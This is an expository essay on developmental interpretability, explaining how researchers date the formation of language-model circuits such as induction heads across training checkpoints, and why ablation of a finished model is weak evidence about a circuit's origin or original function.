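# Dating the origin of neural network circuits and capabilities by comparing checkpoints and models

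## What it means to ask when a circuit arose and what it was first for

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes text, cut into short units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the predictions are good. Researchers have found organised mechanisms inside trained networks, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those mechanisms do.

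How the machinery got there is a separate and less studied question. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, which leaves plenty of room for work on how and why they form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the usual approach to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and the study of formation to embryology. Researchers who study formation have borrowed at least as much from evolutionary biology as from embryology.

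### Training, checkpoints and circuits

Every training step follows the same routine. The model receives a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training program compares those predictions with the real tokens and computes one number, the loss, which is high when the model gave the real tokens low probability. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the rule as

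$$s \to s - \eta \nabla L$$

where $s$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The name of the method is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each step uses only a random sample of the data.

A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in this process. A series of checkpoints is like a fossil record, except that researchers can still run the models. They can feed text to a model from the first hour of training and see what it predicts. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who has long studied training, complained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Many researchers therefore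 rely on a few public releases. One is Pythia, a model family, meaning a set of models that share a developer's design and training recipe, usually in several sizes. Pythia's models are base models, which have been pretrained on text but haven't had the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions or behave in a chosen way.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, using its own learned rule to select those positions. A circuit is a small set of such components, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given task. Researchers usually identify a circuit by intervening on its components. In ablation, they disable a component, for example by replacing its output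 with zero or with its average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal state in one run with the state from another run to see what that state causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that neurons and attention heads often fail to match any single meaningful role, so the date at which one head took shape may not be the date of the circuit.

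An example helps. Suppose the text so far reads "Ilse Brandvold signed the lease, and the agent handed the keys to Ilse", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. "Brandvold" is a good guess for the next token, but it is too rare a surname for general knowledge of English to supply. Two attention heads in different layers can supply it:

1. In an early layer, one head copies onto each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Brandvold" now carries the information that "Ilse" came before.
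2. In a later layer, a second head compares the current token, the second "Ilse", with those records. The best match is at "Brandvold", so the head draws on that position and raises the probability of "Brandvold" as the next token.

The second head is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a researcher ablates the head, the probability of "Brandvold" should fall. For a patching test, the researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "Ilse Tamm" in place of "Ilse Brandvold", takes the head's final output from that run and inserts it into the original run. If the prediction shifts towards "Tamm", the head's output carries the surname.

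Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call induction heads arguably the most studied mechanism in language models. They credit Olsson and colleagues with discovering in 2022 that these heads form abruptly early in training, alongside a rise in in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is due to induction heads.

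### Three dates

A researcher with a set of checkpoints could answer the question "When did the induction head arise?" with any of three dates.

The *detection date* is when a measurement first picks up the structure. For an induction head, the measurement might be the share of the head's attention that lands on the correct earlier token in repeated random text. The date depends on both the measure and the threshold. A head that sends 10% of its attention to the correct token has arisen under a low threshold but not under a higher one.

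The *reliance date* is when the model first uses the structure, so that ablating it makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. A head that attends to the right place doesn't improve predictions until it also copies the right information from there and later layers pass that information on to the output.

The *behaviour date* is when the model starts to complete repeated names, as anyone could check from outside without opening it up.

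These dates can come in any order. A model might complete some repeated names by a cruder method, such as raising the probability of every word already in the text, well before its induction heads do most of this work. The structure may also come first. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that she works from the expectation that a structure and its function should arise together. "Together" has to allow for a short gap, because in her own example, a model that fills in blanked-out words, heads that track grammatical relations formed first and the model's handling of difficult grammar improved straight afterwards.

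Checkpoints also limit how precisely anything can be dated. If a developer saves the weights every 1,000 steps, and a head is absent at step 4,000 and present at step 5,000, researchers can report only an onset bracket, the interval between the last checkpoint where something is absent and the first where it is present. If the behaviour has the same bracket, the order of the two is unknown. A model's reliance on a head can also fade during training. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yin and Steinhardt that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they come to store the task in their weights. A researcher who had only the last checkpoint could then find the head intact and badly misjudge how much it had once mattered.

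### Present function and original function

Dates establish when a structure arose, but the question of what it is *for* has a second ambiguity, which philosophers of biology have debated since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) sets out the main positions. For Robert Cummins, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of the part's history. The heart's pumping contributes to the delivery of oxygen, and a piston's movement contributes to a car's ability to carry people. Larry Wright had earlier proposed that to say the function of X is Z is to say that X is there *because* it does Z. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied that "because" to natural selection, so that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Philosophers call this the selected-effects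 theory.

The philosopher Justin Garson, who defends a version of this view, gives the example of zebra stripes. On the leading theory, stripes deter biting flies. If striped zebras left more offspring for that reason, then deterring flies helps explain why zebras have stripes today. Because a trait's function on this view depends on its past, the trait keeps that function even when it can no longer perform it, and so can malfunction. Cummins rejects this notion of malfunction, and on his account a heart that cannot pump lacks the function of pumping.

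Many philosophers accept both notions of function, using Cummins's to explain what a part contributes and Wright's to explain why it exists. Interpretability needs both too. The *present function* of a component is its effect on the model's behaviour at the checkpoint being studied. This is Cummins's notion, and ablation and patching are ways to measure it. The *original function* is the effect on training loss that first caused training to strengthen the component, which is Wright's notion applied to a training run. No experiment on a single checkpoint measures the original function directly.

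Biologists have often mistaken a trait's current use for the reason it arose. Gould and Lewontin (1979) illustrated this mistake with a Venetian church in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Any dome set on rounded arches leaves triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet. In St Mark's, mosaicists filled these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of the same error when they found a use for a trait and assumed it explained the trait's origin. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up, but that doesn't explain why it had front legs at all, since its ancestors had longer ones. The legs may have shrunk as a by-product of growth in the head and hind limbs. Gould and Lewontin objected most to how little evidence such explanations needed to be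 accepted. One researcher placed a stuffed male bluebird near the same nests three times, saw the resident males attack it less each time, and concluded that males guard against rivals chiefly before the eggs arrive. But the males may just have got used to the dummy, and he had not run the obvious control of showing it for the first time after the eggs were laid.

Three years later, Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed limiting "adaptation" to features that selection built for their current role. They called a feature an "exaptation" if it is useful now but arose for some other use, or for none. Feathers may have arisen for another use, if they began as insulation and only later served for flight. The seams in a young mammal's skull are an exaptation that arose for no use. They help the head through the birth canal, but Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles, which hatch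 from eggs, have them too, which suggests that the seams did not arise to ease birth.

With small changes, the same vocabulary applies to neural networks. *Repurposing* occurs when a component that formed for one function comes to serve another, as feathers did. A *vestige* is a structure that once served a function and no longer does. A *side effect*, the counterpart of a spandrel, arose as a by-product of training and never served the function ascribed to it.

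Gould and Vrba also said that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the matter for feathers. Palaeontologists have since found feathered dinosaurs that could not fly. Yet in 2011 a group of biologists quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still wanted more data before deciding whether early feathers served for display or for warmth. So a date can rule out a possible original function, as it rules out flight when feathers are older than flight, without showing what the original function was. Anyone who dates a circuit should expect to end up in the same position fairly often.

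### Gradient descent in place of natural selection

A circuit can have an original function only if something plays the role of selection. In a network, the gradient update plays that role, since training strengthens a component when doing so lowers the loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that a weight configuration's role in minimising the loss determines its function, much as natural selection determines the function of a trait. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more doubtful, because language models clearly go through something like learning, but it is less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection.

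Arthur argues that cumulative improvement does not require a population whose members reproduce. This responds to the objection that natural selection needs such a population, while a training run has only one network, which does not reproduce. For example, finding a target phrase on a lock with 23 letter wheels would take about $10^{25}$ years by random guessing at one guess a second. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, with one lock and no offspring. Arthur requires only that the system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the one before. Gradient descent seems to meet these conditions, because the weights keep changing, they change more slowly near an optimum, and a small learning rate keeps each set of weights close to the last. Arthur admits that the variation is not random, since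 the gradient steers it, but replies that a breeder steers variation too.

That reply is fair, but persistence is a weaker point. A weight can stay where it is because it works well, or because it has almost no influence on the output and its gradient is therefore close to zero. So survival to the end of training is poor evidence of use, which is one reason to expect vestiges. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but we don't think the function of their hardness is to resist erosion. Garson agrees that functions can arise without reproduction, since some neurons outlast others because of what they do, but he excludes the rocks by requiring that the sorting happen within a population. It is unclear whether the heads of a single network make up a population in his sense, because they are not obviously rivals and the gradient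 adjusts all of them at once.

Fortunately little depends on the word "selection", because the gradient gives original function a fairly exact meaning of its own. After one small step, the loss on that batch changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\right)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the weights. Add up the terms for the weights in one attention head and the result is that head's share of the improvement. Now split the loss into $L_A$, from tokens that complete a repeated name, and $L_B$, from all the others. The part of the change in $L_A$ that comes through weight $i$ is about $-\eta \, \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial s_i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}$. If nearly all of the head's contribution fell on $L_A$ during the steps in which it formed, then completing repeated names was its original function.

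This is an idealisation that holds for small steps and plain gradient descent, whereas common optimisers rescale the gradient and carry over momentum from earlier steps. It also needs records from the right stretch of training, and a researcher who never thought to separate out repeated names would not find them. Splitting the loss is still useful in practice. Biderman and colleagues point to a 2026 result by Kangaslahti and co-workers, who found that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden breakthroughs in particular skills, which become visible only when the loss is split by type of example.

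The missing population matters more when asking what would have happened otherwise. Stripeless zebras once lived alongside striped ones, so selection could act on the difference, but a training run contains no rival network without the induction head. The gradient measures only how small changes to the current weights would affect the loss, so it cannot show whether another structure would have done the same job if the induction head had never formed. Testing that requires training a second model with a training intervention, which is a deliberate change to the data, loss or weights during training, made to test what a structure's development depends on. Palaeontologists can seldom recover the selection pressures on an extinct animal, whereas a developer who kept the data and code can rerun the whole training history.

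### Saphra's case against "interpretability creationism"

Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, makes the best-known argument for studying a model's training history. The title is her term for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She argues that without this history, it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. A structure that looks important may be a vestige or a side effect. It may also have mattered only because something else could not develop without it, as a complex eye cannot develop without light sensing. Ablating part of the finished model does not fully solve the problem, because it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, where the network may fail whether or not the ablated part belonged to its main strategy.

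Her standard example comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Although these neurons seem useful for classification, performance improved when researchers stopped them from developing during training. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, describe them as a vestigial remnant of early training and, a sentence later, as a side effect. These descriptions imply different histories, because only a vestige would once have lowered the loss. The final model's better performance without the neurons is compatible with either.

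Saphra grants that some claims need no history. A researcher can establish from a finished model that a neuron responds to a particular property, or that certain information is accessible inside the network. She says even ancient people could tell that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". The last example is a joke, and because it is false, it somewhat weakens her concession. She also grants that watching a model train is not enough for causal claims, which require interventions, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics.

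One could take her first concession further. The final weights determine everything the finished model will do, so two runs that ended in identical weights would give identical models, however their training differed. Questions about origin are about training history, but that history cannot add a fact about present function. It can still be evidence about present function, sometimes better evidence than a poorly done ablation.

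What kind of evidence, then? Saphra's later essay *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* answers with a bird. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African species, lays eggs with swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European naturalists took the markings for camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they work as signatures, by which a prinia can tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. The camouflage theory rested on looking at eggs. Swynnerton's gained support of several kinds, which Saphra sorts in two ways. Evidence can be observational (two things occur together), correlational (they vary together across many cases) or causal (changing one changes the other). And each of these can come from a finished product or from its development. For an induction head, the six combinations would look like this:

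| | From a finished model | From its development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model has an induction head and completes repeated names | The head appears at one checkpoint and the completions at the next |
| Correlational | Across many trained models, those with stronger induction heads complete more repeated names | Across many training runs, an earlier head goes with earlier completions |
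| Causal | Ablating the head reduces the completions | Preventing the head from forming delays or prevents the completions |

The prinia evidence falls into three of these categories. The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than those of other nesting birds, which is a correlation among end products of evolution. Egg patterns are more elaborate in Africa and Australia than in Europe, where brood parasites have a shorter history. Saphra counts this as an observation of development, treating each continent as a checkpoint. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, its eggs lose their markings over generations, which is a natural experiment on development.

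The comparison between continents fits less well than she suggests. Continents hold separate lineages seen at one moment, so they resemble separately trained models more than checkpoints from one run, and they may differ in many ways besides the age of the parasitism. The island evidence is stronger, but it strictly shows only that parasites *maintain* the markings. A trait can spread for one reason and persist for another, as feathers may have done. Eggs that first acquired their patterns as camouflage could still lose them on an island without parasites, if only parasites had been maintaining the patterns. Likewise, removing a training pressure after a circuit has formed can test whether that pressure maintains the circuit, but not whether it caused the circuit to form. Testing the original function requires intervening before the circuit forms.

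## What tests on a finished model can and cannot say about origins

Few researchers get the chance to intervene before a circuit forms. Most have a finished model and can disable parts of it, so most claims about what a circuit is for rest on ablation. These claims are easily mistaken for claims about why the circuit formed. If removing a head ruins a skill, it does not follow that training built the head to supply that skill. The inference can fail in several ways, one of which begins with the choice of what to put in place of the missing part.

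### Three ways to disable a component

A network cannot run with a gap in it, because later layers need a number from every earlier component. Ablation therefore always means substitution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the damage as

$$\Delta = P(M^{\setminus A}) - P(M)$$

where $M$ is the model, $A$ the component, $M^{\setminus A}$ the model with a substitute for $A$'s output, and $P$ the average loss on some task. The size of $\Delta$ depends heavily on the substitute.

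| Method | Substitute for the component's output | What the damage estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Dependence on getting any output from the component, plus the harm done by an abnormal zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over many inputs | Dependence on how the output varies from input to input |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, chosen at random | The same dependence, plus the harm done by wrong information |

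Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts, and later layers work properly when they receive about 10. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, which changes it by 9 to 11 and may severely damage the model. Mean ablation replaces it with 10, which changes it by at most 1 and may do no harm. Resampling replaces it with the output from another prompt, which changes it by at most 2. Later layers need the component to supply a value near 10, even though that value carries almost no information about the prompt.

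*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly this situation in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Out of about 40,000 activations at one layer, up to four were enormous, the largest around 2,000 against a median of 0.2. The paper tested their effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which a model guessing at random among five tokens would score 5. Setting those four activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their mean values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

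This result does not hold for every model. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many others in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing the massive activations raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000, but Phi-4's only from 6.08 to 6.23. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage.

Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm the substitute itself does, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. A resampled value is a random pick from the possible constants, so on average it can't do less damage than the best one, and any excess must be spoofing.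 They tested this on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So at least two-thirds of a typical score on this task came from the substitute. But the best constant can understate a component's importance. For LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, it would lie near the mean and give a score close to zero, even though the model cannot work without those four numbers.

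The choice of substitute can even create a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one band of inputs seemed slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the three methods agree to within seven points when researchers remove a few important components. When they keep those components and replace everything else, the model still predicts correctly in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better because they also remove components that had been working against the right answer.

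### What a large effect establishes

If the effect is large and holds up under several substitutes, the model relies on the component now, for inputs like the ones tested. This doesn't show that the component formed for this purpose, or that it formed when the behaviour did. For example, a researcher can ablate induction heads and function-vector heads (heads whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate) and rank them by the damage to in-context learning, but the ranking doesn't show which came first or whether one developed from the other.

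A large ablation effect may not show what a component is for, even in the finished model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. The circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of components of the same size and make-up. But on average it did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating the other tasks' circuits when the circuits were found with one method, and 5.4 points more with a second method. Most of the components were shared between tasks, so someone who used them to date the "addition circuit" might be dating machinery that the model uses for many other tasks.

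### How a false history gets in

Training can produce a structure as a by-product of the network's design, and later layers can come to depend on it because they adapt to whatever they receive. Ablating the structure then harms the model, which makes a side effect look like a cause of good performance. Massive activations may be an example. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven billion weights from scratch and varied their design, including the normalisation steps that rescale activations. The largest activation reached 3,818 with the usual arrangement but only 92 with another, while perplexity was almost the same (10.1 and 10.0). So although LLaMA2-7B's performance collapses when its massive activations are removed, a similar model can be trained almost without them and predict just as well. Class-selective neurons in image classifiers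 may be another example.

Still, calling massive activations a side effect may be too strong. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a makeshift for constant terms that the architecture lacks, since they don't form when designers supply those terms. Owen and colleagues found, however, that supplying the terms doesn't prevent them in some models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports experiments that gave small models a separate, protected channel for the answer. The outliers reappeared inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they have a function. The retrained models show that good prediction doesn't require massive activations, but they don't settle whether the original ones were a by-product or one of several ways to do a useful job.

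Ablation can also make a vestige look important. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra imagines heads that specialise early, after which the model develops a richer method that no longer uses them. By then the heads may be entangled with the rest of the network, including parts that generate noise and parts that cancel it. Suppose one component adds 50 to an activation and a later one subtracts 50. Together they have no net effect, but ablating either one leaves every layer after the second off by 50, so both look vital. Ablating both would reveal the cancellation, but the researcher would first have to suspect the pair. Similar pairs exist in the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, where one or two early blocks inject massive activations and a few late blocks add matching values of opposite sign. These blocks are probably not vestiges, since the layers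 in between use the large values, but the late blocks would still look important to prediction even though much of what they do is cancel those values.

*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) comes close to demonstrating such entanglement experimentally. Its small transformers learned to look up values by key, helped by a built-in preference for certain positions that the researchers could turn down. A model trained with the preference on throughout collapsed when they switched it off, but a model trained while they gradually faded it out ended with a circuit that worked without it. The large ablation effect in the first model therefore reflects how it was trained and is weak evidence of what the task requires. The preference was not strictly a vestige in that model, because the model still used it.

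An ablation that has no effect can also mislead about how a model developed, if the model needed the structure only while it was learning. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) tested one such structure in networks that store what they have read in a matrix. This training aid reprocesses the matrix at each read. Of nine models that had solved a memory task with the aid, seven still solved it with the aid removed, though their mean accuracy fell from 97% to 88%. When the researchers faded the aid out over the last 30% of training, 12 of 16 runs finished above 95% without it.

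*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in transformers. Positional embeddings give each attention head explicit information about each token's position in the text. A model trained with them for 14,000 steps and then without them for 2,000 matched a model trained with them for all 16,000 steps, and beat one that never had them.

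Designers added both of those aids, so neither is a learned circuit. There is less evidence that learned structures help training, apart from the training experiments on heads that track grammatical relations. Massive activations may be another example. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they regulate gradients, which concentrate on the first token during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a test in which weakening one path for those gradients suppressed the massive activations. If the proposal is right, part of their function existed only during training, and no ablation of a finished model could measure it, because a finished model in use computes no gradients.

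The remaining mistake is to credit a component that only varies along with the one that produces the behavior. Plain ablation partly guards against this, because removing an idle component changes nothing. It is a less reliable guard when researchers select components by how they change when something else is removed, or search for a combination of directions that passes a test. Two papers from late 2026 examine these practices.

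### Backup components that were already active

When researchers ablate an important head, other components often change and part of the behaviour survives, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it by resampling single heads. If a head directly adds 3 to a token's score and nothing downstream reacts, ablating it should lower the score by 3. For many heads in later layers, the score fell by less than the head's direct contribution, though the repair was imperfect. One obvious explanation of how self-repair arose is that training built backup components.

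McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already found a head in GPT-2 Small that fits a different explanation. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's score, which restrains overconfident copying. When the copying head is ablated, there is nothing left to restrain, so the damage understates what the copying head contributed. They attribute 39% of self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism.

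Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the point is general. They asked four models from different developers whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, the researchers varied it on a scale $\lambda$, where $+1$ is the neuron's normal value, $-1$ its value on the paired statement and $0$ the midpoint. They then measured how much each downstream component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

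$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A spare part should do nothing until the core's signal is gone, then switch on. A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, which they call a counterweight, opposes the core even when the core is intact, and its opposition shrinks in proportion as the core weakens. Suppose the core adds 5 to the correct answer's lead and a counterweight subtracts 2, for a lead of 3. Removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the lead falls by 3 rather than 5. The drop is smaller because the opposition is gone, though it looks as if a spare part had switched on.

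Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the method could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

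The scale also explains some of the disagreement between kinds of ablation. If a core neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then reverses the signal it was meant to remove, because it sets the neuron to $\lambda = -2$, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement does.

The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It comes mostly from one task, measured at one token. The researchers also chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold elsewhere. But the evidence removes the main reason for applying the spare-parts story to these components. Their base models respond in the same way, so the opposition predates post-training. It remains unclear why pretraining produced it. A restraint on overconfidence would lower the loss on ordinary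 text, but these experiments did not test that explanation.

### Features that the model does not implement

*Distributed alignment search* extends patching to test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher picks an intermediate quantity in the algorithm, such as whether to carry a one in an addition, and a program searches the model's activations for a direction that behaves like that quantity. For example, a model adding 27 and 64 should answer 91. If the program replaces the value along that direction with the value from adding 18 and 11, which requires no carry, the answer should become 81. When such swaps reliably work, researchers usually conclude that the model implements the algorithm.

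Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show why that conclusion can be false. Adding a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female, but has no outgoing connections, cannot change a model's behaviour. Yet a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls singular and plural verbs can pass the test, because swapping values along it makes a difference in gender affect the verb. They call such a direction a parasite feature, and prove that under fairly mild geometric conditions some linear transformation always produces one.

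They then found parasites in real models. In Pythia-1B, they searched for and found a rule by which male subjects take "is" and female subjects take "are", which no competent model of English should contain. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a carry-the-one feature. The model gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right. It still got 98.8% right when the researchers deleted the two dimensions behind the supposed feature, compared with an average of 99.12% when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. So the model barely uses the feature in normal operation, if at all.

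Self-repair could hide some genuine use of the carry feature, and the model may represent carrying in a form that a linear search would miss. The search also allowed a slightly more flexible transformation than the usual rotation, and the rotation had failed to find the feature. A similar theorem covers rotations, but under stricter conditions. Even so, running the same search on a series of checkpoints could produce a clear onset bracket for a feature that the model never had.

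### When present function is enough

Many people who study a circuit may not need its history. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most interpretability researchers ask how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way. She gave the example of a neuron that makes a model produce more French when someone increases its activation. She said that knowing this doesn't explain why the model works as it does, and that the explanation matters for predicting how it will behave in future.

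Whether a circuit's origin matters depends on what will happen to the model. An edit acts on the final weights, so anyone can find out what deleting the French neuron would do by deleting it and testing the model. Li and Subramani's wider tests of finished models suggest that an edit aimed at one task's heads and MLP blocks will often damage other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific but less consistent. The neurons shared across a task's examples made up a median of about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. None of these measurements required knowing when anything formed. Sutter and colleagues also exposed their parasites without looking at earlier checkpoints.

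The origin of a model's features matters when someone plans more training. An engineer who wants to store LLaMA2-7B's activations at lower numerical precision must preserve the four massive ones, whatever their origin, but an engineer designing its successor would like to know whether the new model has to develop them. Ablating LLaMA2-7B cannot show this, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues had to train new models to find out.

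## Dating a structure by measuring it at successive checkpoints

Training new models is expensive, and anyone who wants to know when a circuit formed can often avoid it by going back through the checkpoints of a model that already exists. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the structure is present and low when it is absent.
2. Compute the score at every available checkpoint.
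3. Find out how high the score gets by chance, and set a threshold above that.
4. Report the onset bracket in which the score crosses the threshold.

Each step involves a choice, and a different choice can move the date a long way.

### Choosing a score and a threshold

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, introduced a simple score for induction heads. They feed the model a string of 25 random tokens repeated four times. Knowledge of English is no help with random tokens, so the model can predict them only by looking back at an earlier copy. For each token after the first copy, the score takes the share of a head's attention that lands on whatever followed that same token earlier:

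$$\text{PM}_h = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \;\; \sum_{j<i,\; x_{j-1} = x_i} A^{h}_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from position $i$ to position $j$, and $Q$ is the set of positions after the first copy. Suppose "lamp" comes just before "seven" in the random string. If 60% of the head's attention from the second "lamp" goes to the first "seven", that position contributes 0.6. A perfect head scores close to 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far scores about 0.03.

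The prefix-matching score does not measure copying, which Olsson and colleagues score separately on a scale from −1 to 1. One head that helped a 40-layer model translate scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Prefix matching alone therefore gives only a detection date.

Both scores also describe an idealised head. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, described a test on small two-layer models. His group replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule of attending to exact matches and the first token. The rule recovered about 65% of the difference in loss between a working head and an ablated one. Extending the rule to match on two preceding tokens as well as one recovered another 10%. Even the extended rule didn't capture the rest of the head's contribution.

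Setting the threshold requires knowing what scores chance produces. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention heads in three models with about a billion active weights each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Xu scored each head by dividing its attention to the correct token by its typical attention to other positions. Xu then recomputed this ratio 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints, each time with a random position in place of the correct one. The 99th percentile of these random scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 from step 1,000 to the end of training, so one threshold can be used throughout that period. The highest random score varied too much to serve as a baseline, ranging from 7 to 767, because a head occasionally concentrates on the randomly chosen position.

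Exceeding chance is a weak criterion. At step 1,000, 20 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads had a ratio above the 99th percentile, and the highest ratio was 125. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit only when its ratio exceeds 50, a stricter and rather arbitrary threshold that gives later dates.

### A worked example in Pythia

Each Pythia training step uses 2.1 million tokens. The family has 154 public checkpoints per model, at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B is head 4 of layer 4. In Xu's main series its ratio was 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000, so it passed 50 somewhere in between. Xu's separate measurement at step 1,000 found that the best head in the model had already reached 125. Suppose this was the same head. The bracket then depends on which checkpoints the researcher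 has:

| Checkpoints available | Bracket in steps | Bracket in tokens | Width in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 | 512 to 1,000 | 1.07 to 2.10 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 512, 2,000, 3,000 | 512 to 2,000 | 1.07 to 4.19 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 512, 3,000 | 512 to 3,000 | 1.07 to 6.29 billion | 5.2 billion |

The model is the same in every row. The head could have crossed the threshold anywhere inside a bracket, so the midpoint isn't a best estimate.

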